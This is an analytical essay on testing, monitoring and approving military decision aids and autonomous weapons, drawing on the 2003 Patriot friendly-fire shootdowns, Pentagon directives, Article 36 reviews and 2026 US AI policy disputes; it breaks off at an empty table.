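Testing an autonomous weapon adequately is expensive because it takes so many trials. To have 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 encounters, a force would need about 3,000 independent, realistic trials with no such mistakes. Those trials would support the claim only for the mix of conditions they covered. Five types of vessel, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three levels of jamming already make 180 combinations. Simulation can cover many of them cheaply, but it leaves out anything its designers didn't think to include.

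Human supervision becomes harder as machines do more. The German company Helsing has tested software that flew a Gripen fighter, with a person on board to supervise, against a piloted one. Other projects aim to have one pilot direct several autonomous aircraft. Wood and colleagues warn that this could overload the pilot, and that commanders may come to see human input as a delay to remove. People may also be unable to work out why a swarm of drones behaves as it does, either at the time or later.

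The evidence that autonomy improves accuracy is therefore better than the evidence that it improves restraint. Restraint seems most achievable for a slow machine near its own base, with a working link and time to warn people. A one-way drone over a city has few of these advantages. Anyone who claims that a weapon will hold its fire should have to show it in trials where holding fire is correct, including some with the link cut. If the weapon encounters 60 fishing boats in varied, realistic conditions and attacks none, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would attack fewer than one in 20. A rate just under one in 20 would still be far too high for a harbour that fishing boats cross every morning.

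## Checking whether a system has changed category in use

A trial covers only the mode, connections and approval rules that the testers used. Once the system is in service, a force can change any of these without rebuilding it. An operator can switch to a mode that fires without approval. Engineers can connect a planning tool to a weapon, either directly or through another program. Reviewers can also keep approving recommendations after they have stopped checking them (passive approval). Any of these changes can turn a decision aid into an autonomous function in practice, and the original assessment will then be out of date.

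### Modes on Aegis and Patriot

A change of mode is usually the easiest to see. On Aegis, a crew can remove the need for approval by switching to Auto Special. Crews also use "doctrine statements" to set the conditions under which the system's programs act, so a new statement can change what the ship does automatically even if nobody changes the mode. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System can either recommend an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fire weapons, jam the threat or launch decoys, according to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*.

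The US Army's Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only after an operator authorises the engagement, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, says the Army told crews in its original guidance not to use the automatic mode.

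Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too quickly for operators to handle each step themselves. The Army came to trust the mode despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced operators' training and put less experienced people in its crews. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes the system moving "by degrees" from manual control to human supervision of automatic control, while training and procedures did not keep up.

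### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), supports this sequence:

1. The Tornado's identification equipment should have answered a coded radio query from the Patriot battery. It had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about.
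2. The battery's encrypted query was working, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer.
3. Patriot's software compared the Tornado's flight path with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado met them.
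4. The crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms.
5. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely apart from headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The crew was also monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal.

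*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the self-defence rules and had not been negligent. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile but doesn't name the engagement mode. On that account, Patriot was working as a decision aid, but the crew had a minute to decide and almost nothing to check its output against.

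### The F/A-18

According to Hawley, commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Patriot radars operating close together can produce false missile tracks when they follow the same aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the first error to one of these "ghost tracks". A battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre. A second battery, nearer the front, also reported the missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone more confident, according to the official summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy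 Jet* (2004). But both batteries were using the same kind of equipment, so the second report was a weak check on the first.

The officer directing the battle from the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile, it turned on its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead and killed White.

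Other accounts of the launch differ. Lewis writes that an operator approved Patriot's recommendation without independently examining the available information. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. Lewis was well informed too, since he briefed a Pentagon task force on Patriot's performance in the war. Hawley's account still seems the most likely, because it explains how an officer could cause a launch without meaning to.

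| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or identification error | The aircraft didn't answer the query, and its descent met the criteria for a missile | Radar interference produced a track of a missile that didn't exist |
| What the crew received | A symbol for a missile heading towards them | Reports of the same missile from two batteries |
| The crew's trust | They fired within about a minute, as their training had taught them | Each report made the others seem more reliable |
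| Effect of the mode | Unclear; the inquiry describes the crew launching the missile | Automatic mode made readying a launcher equivalent to firing it, on Hawley's account |

If Lewis is right about the F/A-18, the operator needed to examine the recommendation more carefully before approving it. If Hawley is right, the crew also needed a clear display of the mode and a separate command to fire, because the officer didn't realise that the order would fire a missile.

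An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on Patriot's developers and on officials who left known identification problems for operators to handle, which is a useful correction to accounts that blame only the crew's overtrust. The Defense Science Board (2005) also couldn't understand why nobody had properly fixed the poor identification seen in many exercises.

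The Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war but only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. But the procedures also had a benefit, since Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles and none caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

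After the second shootdown, the Air Force prohibited Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This put a human decision back in the process without changing the equipment. It also made Patriot much less useful, because crews often have too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is coming. Hawley notes that, luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

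### SIPRI's three factors

Blanchard and Bruun use Patriot to show that a system's category can depend on its configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements as well as its design. They recommend attention to three factors, which an assessor can turn into questions:

- **Operating conditions.** When does the system work as a decision aid, and when as an autonomous weapon? For Patriot, a mass missile attack might justify automatic mode, but an afternoon of returning friendly aircraft would not.
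- **Connections.** What can the hardware and software do, and can an output reach a weapon? A launcher on standby breaks that path, and a ready launcher restores it.
- **Authority.** Who may approve which actions, and do the controls enforce this? The Air Force changed this factor when it took over approval of Patriot's shots.

Blanchard and Bruun warn that the distinction between decision aids and autonomous weapons can blur in practice, and that automation bias can turn a human into a "passive approver". A decision aid then becomes, in effect, an autonomous weapon, because its outputs lead to attacks without anyone really judging them.

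Assessors also have to consider the factors together. In 2003, a Patriot could fire by itself only when it was in automatic mode and its launchers were ready. It couldn't fire in automatic mode while the launchers were on standby, and in semi-automatic mode with ready launchers it still needed an operator's authorisation. An assessor who approved each setting separately could therefore have missed the danger.

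### New connections

A new connection between programs can be harder to notice than a change of mode, because each program may keep working as it did before. Suppose a tool labels vehicles in drone video for an analyst. Engineers then link it to an artillery system, so that the gun crew receives the coordinates directly. The labels are just as accurate, but fewer people see them before someone fires. If a later update lets the guns fire automatically at any vehicle labelled with at least 95% confidence, the tool has become part of an autonomous weapon system.

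Connecting two systems can also create errors that neither would make alone. *Machine Failing* describes one possible explanation for why the USS Vincennes crew believed the Iranian airliner was descending. Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one entered by another ship, the USS Sides. By the time the Vincennes crew asked about the old number, the computer had given it to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Other explanations remain plausible, including that the crew mistook falling distance readings for altitude. But an assessor who tested the Vincennes by itself couldn't have found a fault that depended on data from another ship.

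Armed forces are now adding connections between systems quickly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point to the link between Claude and Maven, which Central Command used in the Iran war. The US Army is also developing a command network that links drones, artillery, aircraft and AI analysis. Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, says that such networks have cut the time from sensor to shooter from minutes to milliseconds, though the article also gives the new time as seconds.

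Nobody can review a target in milliseconds, so the figure must be the time taken either by data transfer or by a process without a human decision. Data transfer seems more likely, because an officer whom Osborn interviewed describes commanders making decisions from shared data. An assessor who hears such a claim should ask when the measurement starts and stops, and whether it includes the time a person takes to decide.

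### When approval becomes passive

Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He complains that officials claim to have kept "positive human control" when they have little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

Workload can have the same effect on a well-trained crew. An analyst who receives 48 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and takes no breaks can spend ten minutes on each. At 1,440 recommendations, the analyst has 20 seconds for each, about the time one Israeli officer described spending on each target in Gaza. The tool and its approval rule may be identical in both cases. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the force would need 30 analysts to check all 1,440 in one shift.

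A force can reach this point without anyone deciding to stop checking. Five doublings would raise the number of recommendations from 48 to 1,536, and each new version of the system might look like an improvement. The average time per recommendation can also be misleading, because if 40 of the 48 arrive in the first hour, the analyst has only 90 seconds for each of those.

Operators can also become passive in approving a system's actions when they have too little to do. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review after the 2003 shootdowns, described the Patriot crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who watch a reliable machine for long periods become less alert, and they need time to understand the situation when something goes wrong. They may also have lost the skills to intervene. According to an Army briefing reported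 in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened Patriot officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft.

Approval times are a useful warning, but they don't reliably show how careful a review was, so the assessor also has to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes. An experienced analyst may need only a few seconds to confirm a tank in open desert, and an analyst who takes ten minutes may have spent most of that time on something else.

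### The American moves of 2026

The US military is making plans that could change the category of its targeting software. For example, the joint targeting doctrine it revised in April foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

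The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them. The doctrine doesn't move any existing system into a new category by itself, but a unit that used the doctrine to replace approval with monitoring would change its system's category, even if the software stayed the same.

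On 25 June the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to connect AI agents to its users and systems. According to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The project's first uses include predictive targeting. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* explains that the department wants units to share a common network instead of building separate tools. Sharing could make the agents easier to monitor, but if one agent uses another's output, a mistake could pass through several agents before a person sees it.

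The Pentagon says its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said Agent Network would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

These assurances describe a decision aid, but MeriTalk reports that the network will keep people in "supervisory roles". Hawley uses "supervisory control" to mean being on the loop. The Pentagon may mean only that commanders will direct the agents' work, so the phrase doesn't prove that the assurances are false. An assessor would need to see what happens when a commander doesn't respond. The network is still a decision aid if the process stops, but it is an autonomous function if the process continues to an attack.

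Even if the process does stop, a commander could approve every option without reading it, and the Pentagon's statement would still be formally true. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing of Agent Network, but tests before deployment can't show how carefully commanders will examine its options after six months of daily use. Someone has to keep measuring that care while the system is in use.

### What to monitor, and when to reassess

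The table suggests what a force could record and when it should reassess a system. The numbers are only starting points. The assessor should set the final values before deployment, because afterwards there will be pressure to accept whatever the unit has become used to doing.

| Measure | What to record | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | How long users spend on each output, and whether they open the original evidence | More than 5% of decisions take less time than the fastest proper check |
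| Approvals and overrides | The share of outputs that users approve, reject or stop, by user and type of target | The approval rate changes by more than five percentage points, or overrides stop |
| Planted test errors | How many errors reviewers catch each month | Reviewers miss at least five out of 20, if the assessment assumed a 90% catch rate |
| Connections | Every program, sensor and weapon that sends data to the system or receives data from it | Before a new connection goes live, or at once if someone finds an unapproved one |
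| Modes and settings | Each change, who made it and how long it lasted | Before anyone uses a combination the assessment didn't cover, or at once if a crew mistakes its current mode |
| Operating conditions | The area, the threat, and the mix of friendly, civilian and enemy traffic | Before a planned move outside the tested conditions, or as soon as an unplanned one becomes clear |

The assessor can find the minimum time for a proper check by timing experienced analysts as they examine the original evidence and a separate source. Records should show the time per decision in the busiest hour as well as the average. A force should also reassess the system before any planned increase in output that would push review times below the minimum.

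**Approvals and overrides.** Suppose 10% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers approve all the correct ones. If they catch 90% of the errors, they will approve 910 recommendations, or 91%. If they become careless and catch only 20%, their approval rate will rise to 98%. The rate would also be about 98% if they still caught 90% of errors but a better model made errors in only 2% of its recommendations. A change in the approval rate is therefore a reason to investigate, and planted errors can help to show whether the reviewers or the model changed.

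**Planted test errors.** The closest official support for planting test errors is a Defense Science Board recommendation, which Hawley quotes, that Patriot training should include "unbriefed surprises". The recommendation was about training, so it isn't evidence that planted errors work as a monitoring tool in service. Because a planted error could affect a real weapon, the force should plant them only in exercises or a copy of the live system, with no connection to a weapon.

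With 20 planted errors a month, reviewers whose true catch rate is still 90% would miss five or more in about 4% of months, causing a false alarm roughly once every two years. If their catch rate had fallen to 60%, the test would detect the drop in about 95% of months. It would detect a fall to 80% in only about 37% of months, so the assessor should also combine several months' results to look for a gradual decline.

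After every update, engineers should compare the system's actual network connections with the approved list and trace each output to the person or machine that finally acts on it. A new data source needs assessment even when the program receiving it hasn't changed, because outdated intelligence can make a reliable program produce bad recommendations.

The assessor has to examine every available mode in advance, in combination with settings such as launcher status, and specify when crews may use it, because a crew can't wait for a new assessment while missiles are arriving. A crew that switches to an approved mode under the specified conditions then only needs to log the change. If the crew stays in automatic mode after the attack ends, or starts using it every day, the force should reassess the system.

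**Operating conditions.** A change in the surroundings can make an approved mode unsafe. If an air defence unit moves from an empty stretch of sea to a busy air corridor, the number of friendly and civilian aircraft it could mistake for threats may increase a hundredfold, even if its mode and connections stay the same.

Someone also needs the authority to act on these warnings. Hawley wrote a 1992 paper on the risks of automated air defence and argued against relying on Patriot's automatic mode, but says he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's account, but it suggests that the Army had a warning 11 years before the deaths. Before deployment, a force should name an officer who will receive the monitoring results and can order the system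 out of automatic mode, disconnect it from a weapon or reduce the number of recommendations until the new assessment is complete.

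## Choosing tests, approvals and limits for each category

An officer can take a failing system out of use only if a rule gives them that power, and the existing rules are uneven. The strictest ones cover autonomous weapons. Few rules are written specifically for decision aids, even those that recommend targets, and many of the rules for personnel software come from civilian government. Most of the rules depend on what kind of equipment a system is, not on how much harm its errors can do, so an assessor should treat them as a minimum.

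### Autonomous weapons

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters operational use, unless it is exempt. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

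Before development, the officials mostly review plans. They check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. The developer also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

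Before a weapon is fielded, the officials look for results from realistic tests, which must include an enemy trying to defeat it. Operators need training and clear controls for switching functions on and off. The developer has to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

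Later changes need tests to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved, the weapon needs a new senior review. This rule is sensible, but it would be hard to apply to a weapon that keeps learning in service, because three senior officials can't meet every time it adjusts its model. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* also warns that certification may become less certain once such a weapon meets conditions it wasn't tested in. It would be safer to freeze the model in service and test each new version before release.

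The directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks. It calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements and lists minimum thresholds for risk and reliability among the things researchers should develop. The acceptable rate varies with the mission, but without a number, two sets of reviewers could approve weapons with very different rates. The assessor should ask for a written limit before testing starts, because the limit determines how many trials the force needs to run.

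Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by attacking equipment during a sudden or mass attack
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that are exempt from the senior review must still meet the testing requirements, and acquisition guidance should make programmes document why they are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

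The exemptions for defence are reasonable, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But they depend on what the weapon is meant to attack, not on what it might hit by mistake. In 2003, Patriot batteries that were looking for missiles killed three airmen in two crewed aircraft. A similar battery protecting a base could probably qualify for an exemption today. A homing missile fired at a particular enemy radar also avoids the senior review because it counts as semi-autonomous, even though it might home in on a different radar.

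Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior reviews are. Human Rights Watch reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the review process in the directive's 2012 version. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. DefenseScoop (2023) found the department still quiet on the subject that October. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews and refusals without revealing details of the weapons, which there may be good reasons to keep secret.

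### The overdue revision

By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published the update that President Trump's June 2026 memorandum required by 3 September, so the 2023 requirements still apply.

The White House memorandum gives only a few hints about the new version. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but doesn't specify whether the phrase about human judgement should stay. It also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a supervisor on the loop could meet that definition even if the supervisor didn't approve any attacks. The memorandum also ordered that standard methods for testing national security AI be developed within 120 days, by 3 October, but some of these methods may remain classified.

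Congress could make the review harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the existing review process into law, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Weapons would need a way for a human to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting. The House version is less specific and gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang described it as uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass Congress.

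The intervention requirement would be hard to reconcile with drones that continue an attack after jamming cuts their link. It would more clearly rule out a design like that of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the drone apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator. A legal duty to test would also achieve little without enough testers, and the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the department had cut by two-thirds.

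ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it is too short to check a target against separate intelligence. The rule also wouldn't limit how many decisions one person must make at once. If one person supervises ten drones that each propose a target every five seconds, they have half a second per decision.

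### Decision aids and Article 36

The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, so software that only recommends targets can avoid the senior review. It is less clear whether international law requires a legal review of such software.

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

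Article 36 clearly covers autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun explain that it is less clear whether it covers decision aids, because they inform an attack but don't carry it out. Whether it covers components such as critical software is especially uncertain.

The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the article should apply widely. As Blanchard and Bruun summarise its position, a decision aid is a "means" of warfare if it is integrated into a weapon platform, and a "method" if it influences how people use weapons. On this view, a state should review a tool that nominates targets even if the tool is not connected to a weapon. The article would probably not cover an aid on a ship's bridge that only helps officers avoid collisions.

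The Red Cross makes a persuasive case for reviewing software that nominates targets, because a force that can nominate a thousand targets in a day fights differently from one that can nominate fifty. But the criterion "influences how people use weapons" has no obvious limit and would also cover weather forecasts. States could start by reviewing any software that names, ranks or excludes particular targets, or that estimates civilian harm. Blanchard and Bruun note that states and experts have yet to address the question systematically.

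A legal review can't replace a safety assessment, because a tool may be lawful and still make many mistakes. The review also has to cover how people will use the tool. The user of an autonomous weapon judges whether an attack will be lawful before activating it, and that judgement can become out of date while the weapon is searching. With a decision aid, it is hard to settle how far a commander may rely on the output when judging whether an attack is lawful. Lawyers should therefore review the procedure for checking recommendations together with the software.

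The formula for harmful events shows that the approval rules can be a poor match for the risk. Suppose an autonomous boat attacks 20 targets, 10% of them by mistake, and nobody catches the errors. If half of the mistakes do physical harm, the boat causes one harmful event. A decision aid that nominates 1,000 targets with the same rates of error and harm causes 40 if its reviewers catch only 20% of the errors. The rules would still require two senior reviews for the boat and none for the decision aid.

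In the United States, the main general guidance for such tools is a 2021 memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that the memo isn't a department instruction, though the Pentagon had signalled that people should follow it. NPR also reported on a GAO survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, in a story carried by KJZZ as *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment.

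It is worrying that anyone building a targeting tool might not know whether someone will monitor it. The sample was small, though, at ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The department agreed with the GAO that it should address the shortage, but hadn't done so by 22 October.

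Congress has ordered a new steering committee to report by 31 January 2027 on how the Pentagon should evaluate and govern advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A more formal policy may follow. Until then, an assessor who wants a proper test of a decision aid and its users will often have to write that requirement into the contract or the unit's orders.

### Personnel and support software

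The American rules for optimisation software depend partly on whether it runs in a "national security system". The legal definition generally excludes routine applications for payroll, logistics and personnel management, so an ordinary recruitment tool would usually come under the rules for other government AI, while a warship's radar tracker would not. The White House memorandum cites the guidance M-25-21 as an example of the rules for AI outside national security systems, and calls for the rules for national security systems to match them where appropriate. Software used in promotion decisions is also subject to laws on what a promotion board may consider.

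British forces must follow the Equality Act 2010, which forbids racial discrimination and, with a narrow exception, sex discrimination in recruitment. Applicants can sue over such discrimination, but the Act's employment rules on age and disability don't apply to service in the armed forces. Data protection law also covers applicants' records, subject to exemptions for defence. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers support tools as well as weapons, though the ministry can rewrite this policy itself.

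The Pentagon has written more specific requirements for another support use, AI that helps write software. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.

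These are good rules, and personnel offices could copy them. Programmers who use AI to change safety-critical functions currently have clearer instructions than officers who use it to decide which files a promotion board will review.

For sensors and maintenance software, the safety standard MIL-STD-882E bases the required work on the mishap that could result. This matches the work to the potential harm better than a rule based on whether something is a weapon.

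### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to approve defences against drones more quickly. ExecutiveGov describes the main changes:

- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- Systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, won't face extensive legal review.
- A service can't repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
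- Officials should give interim or time-limited approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. The known changes mainly affect who handles the paperwork, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force instead of a deputy general counsel. The corrected version also drops a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a review before fielding. It tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

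One argument for faster approval is that people can die while a working defence waits for it. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases, and several services may also spend months checking the same equipment. Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly is a greater danger to national security than imperfectly aligned AI. He also wants faster adoption of drones, partly through a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should start operating by October 2027.

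Hegseth is right that delay belongs in a risk assessment. Suppose drones have a 2% chance each month of killing five people at a base, and a new interceptor would prevent 80% of those deaths. Each month without it would lead to an average of 0.08 more deaths. Suppose also that a safety review would reduce the chance that the interceptor ever brings down an airliner carrying 150 people from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, saving an average of 0.15 lives. The review would be worth doing if it delayed the interceptor by one month, but not if it delayed it by three.

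Real assessors won't know these probabilities so precisely, but the example shows why they need to estimate both risks and why a quick review can be better than a slow one or none.

A deadline doesn't produce missing evidence. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the information they need, which protects them somewhat, but only if they have agreed beforehand what that information is. Interim approval is useful if it expires on a fixed date and the force collects data in the meantime, but a system is hard to withdraw once troops depend on it. ARI makes this argument about military AI generally and wants developers to show that a system is robust before the Pentagon awards the contract.

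The memo's weakest part is its light treatment of sensors. A passive sensor can't hurt anyone by itself, but it could mislabel a light aircraft as a drone and send that label to an interceptor. Many counter-drone weapons could also qualify for the directive's exemptions for defence, so the legal and safety reviews that the memo shortens may be the most important checks left. An assessor should use the shortened reviews only for a sensor whose output doesn't reach a weapon, or reaches it only through a person who can check that output by other means.

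The rule against repeating safety reviews is better, as long as "the same use" also means the same surroundings. Approval based on tests at a desert range shouldn't cover use at a base beside a civilian airport.

The Pentagon could also save time without dropping tests. The GAO found that its policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely left out leading testing practices, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and getting feedback from users throughout. Testers who join at the start can find faults while they are still cheap to fix, instead of arriving at the end, when testers can usually only delay the programme.

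### Limits set by suppliers

A supplier can restrict what customers do with its software. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why an assessor shouldn't rely on this.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented. It also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

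Anthropic argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV. The Pentagon wants no limits beyond the law but says its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. If that's true, the disagreement about weapons is more about what the military may do later than what it does now.

Both sides have a reasonable point. A developer knows things about its model's weaknesses that a commander doesn't. But a company can't see the battle and isn't accountable to voters, and a force can't safely depend on a tool that its supplier might withdraw during an operation. "Any lawful use" also settles only whether a use is legal, not whether the model is reliable enough for it. A developer's limits can therefore be useful even for lawful uses, just as an engine maker's temperature limit is useful even if exceeding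 it is legal.

The June memorandum backed the Pentagon's position. It says no company should be able to block or disable AI that US forces depend on, and orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, write that the termination rule is largely considered a response to the Anthropic dispute.

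The memorandum also forbids suppliers from making material changes to a model without the government's knowledge and approval. This should improve safety, because an unannounced update could invalidate earlier test results.

The court case was still open in late October. Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Parties normally ask for this after losing before a smaller panel of judges.

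Whatever the court decides, a force can change suppliers or renegotiate its contracts. An assessor should treat a supplier's restriction as a warning about where the model may be unreliable, ask for the evidence behind it, and set the force's own limit. If the supplier doesn't support a use, the force should assume that nobody has tested the model for it.

### International talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in a group of government experts that states set up in 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. In September 2026, the group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which is useful progress but doesn't prohibit anything. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, so states have to apply the general laws of war.

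The larger dispute is over how much control humans must keep. American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement, while campaigners want the stronger standard of meaningful human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

Decision aids had no dedicated international forum when Blanchard and Bruun wrote their 2025 report for SIPRI. They offer governments three options:

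- **Add decision aids to the existing talks on autonomous weapons.** Diplomats could use a decade of work on human control. But the group mostly avoids discussing particular technologies, so it might neglect problems specific to AI. Decision aids also have so many uses that the discussion could become superficial.
- **Create a separate process.** It could cover data collection, surveillance and human rights as well as attacks. It would also take time and money, and might produce rules that contradict those for autonomous weapons.
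- **Take no specific approach.** Governments would discuss military AI in general. This is flexible, but the results would probably be too vague to deal with the particular risks of decision aids.

Blanchard and Bruun think any of these could be justified and that the choice depends on what states are willing to support. One version of the second option, a working group on decision aids within the existing experts' group, seems the most practical if it concentrates on targeting. The Patriot air defence system can be a decision aid in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another, so the same diplomats should work on the rules for both.

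### Minimum requirements by category

In the table, "law" means a binding legal duty, and "policy" means a US military rule that the Pentagon can change or sometimes waive. "Recommendation" means a step that the evidence supports but the general rules above don't specifically require. The laws of war apply to every attack, whichever system the force uses.

| Category | Minimum tests | Who approves | What should stop deployment |
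|---|---|---|---|
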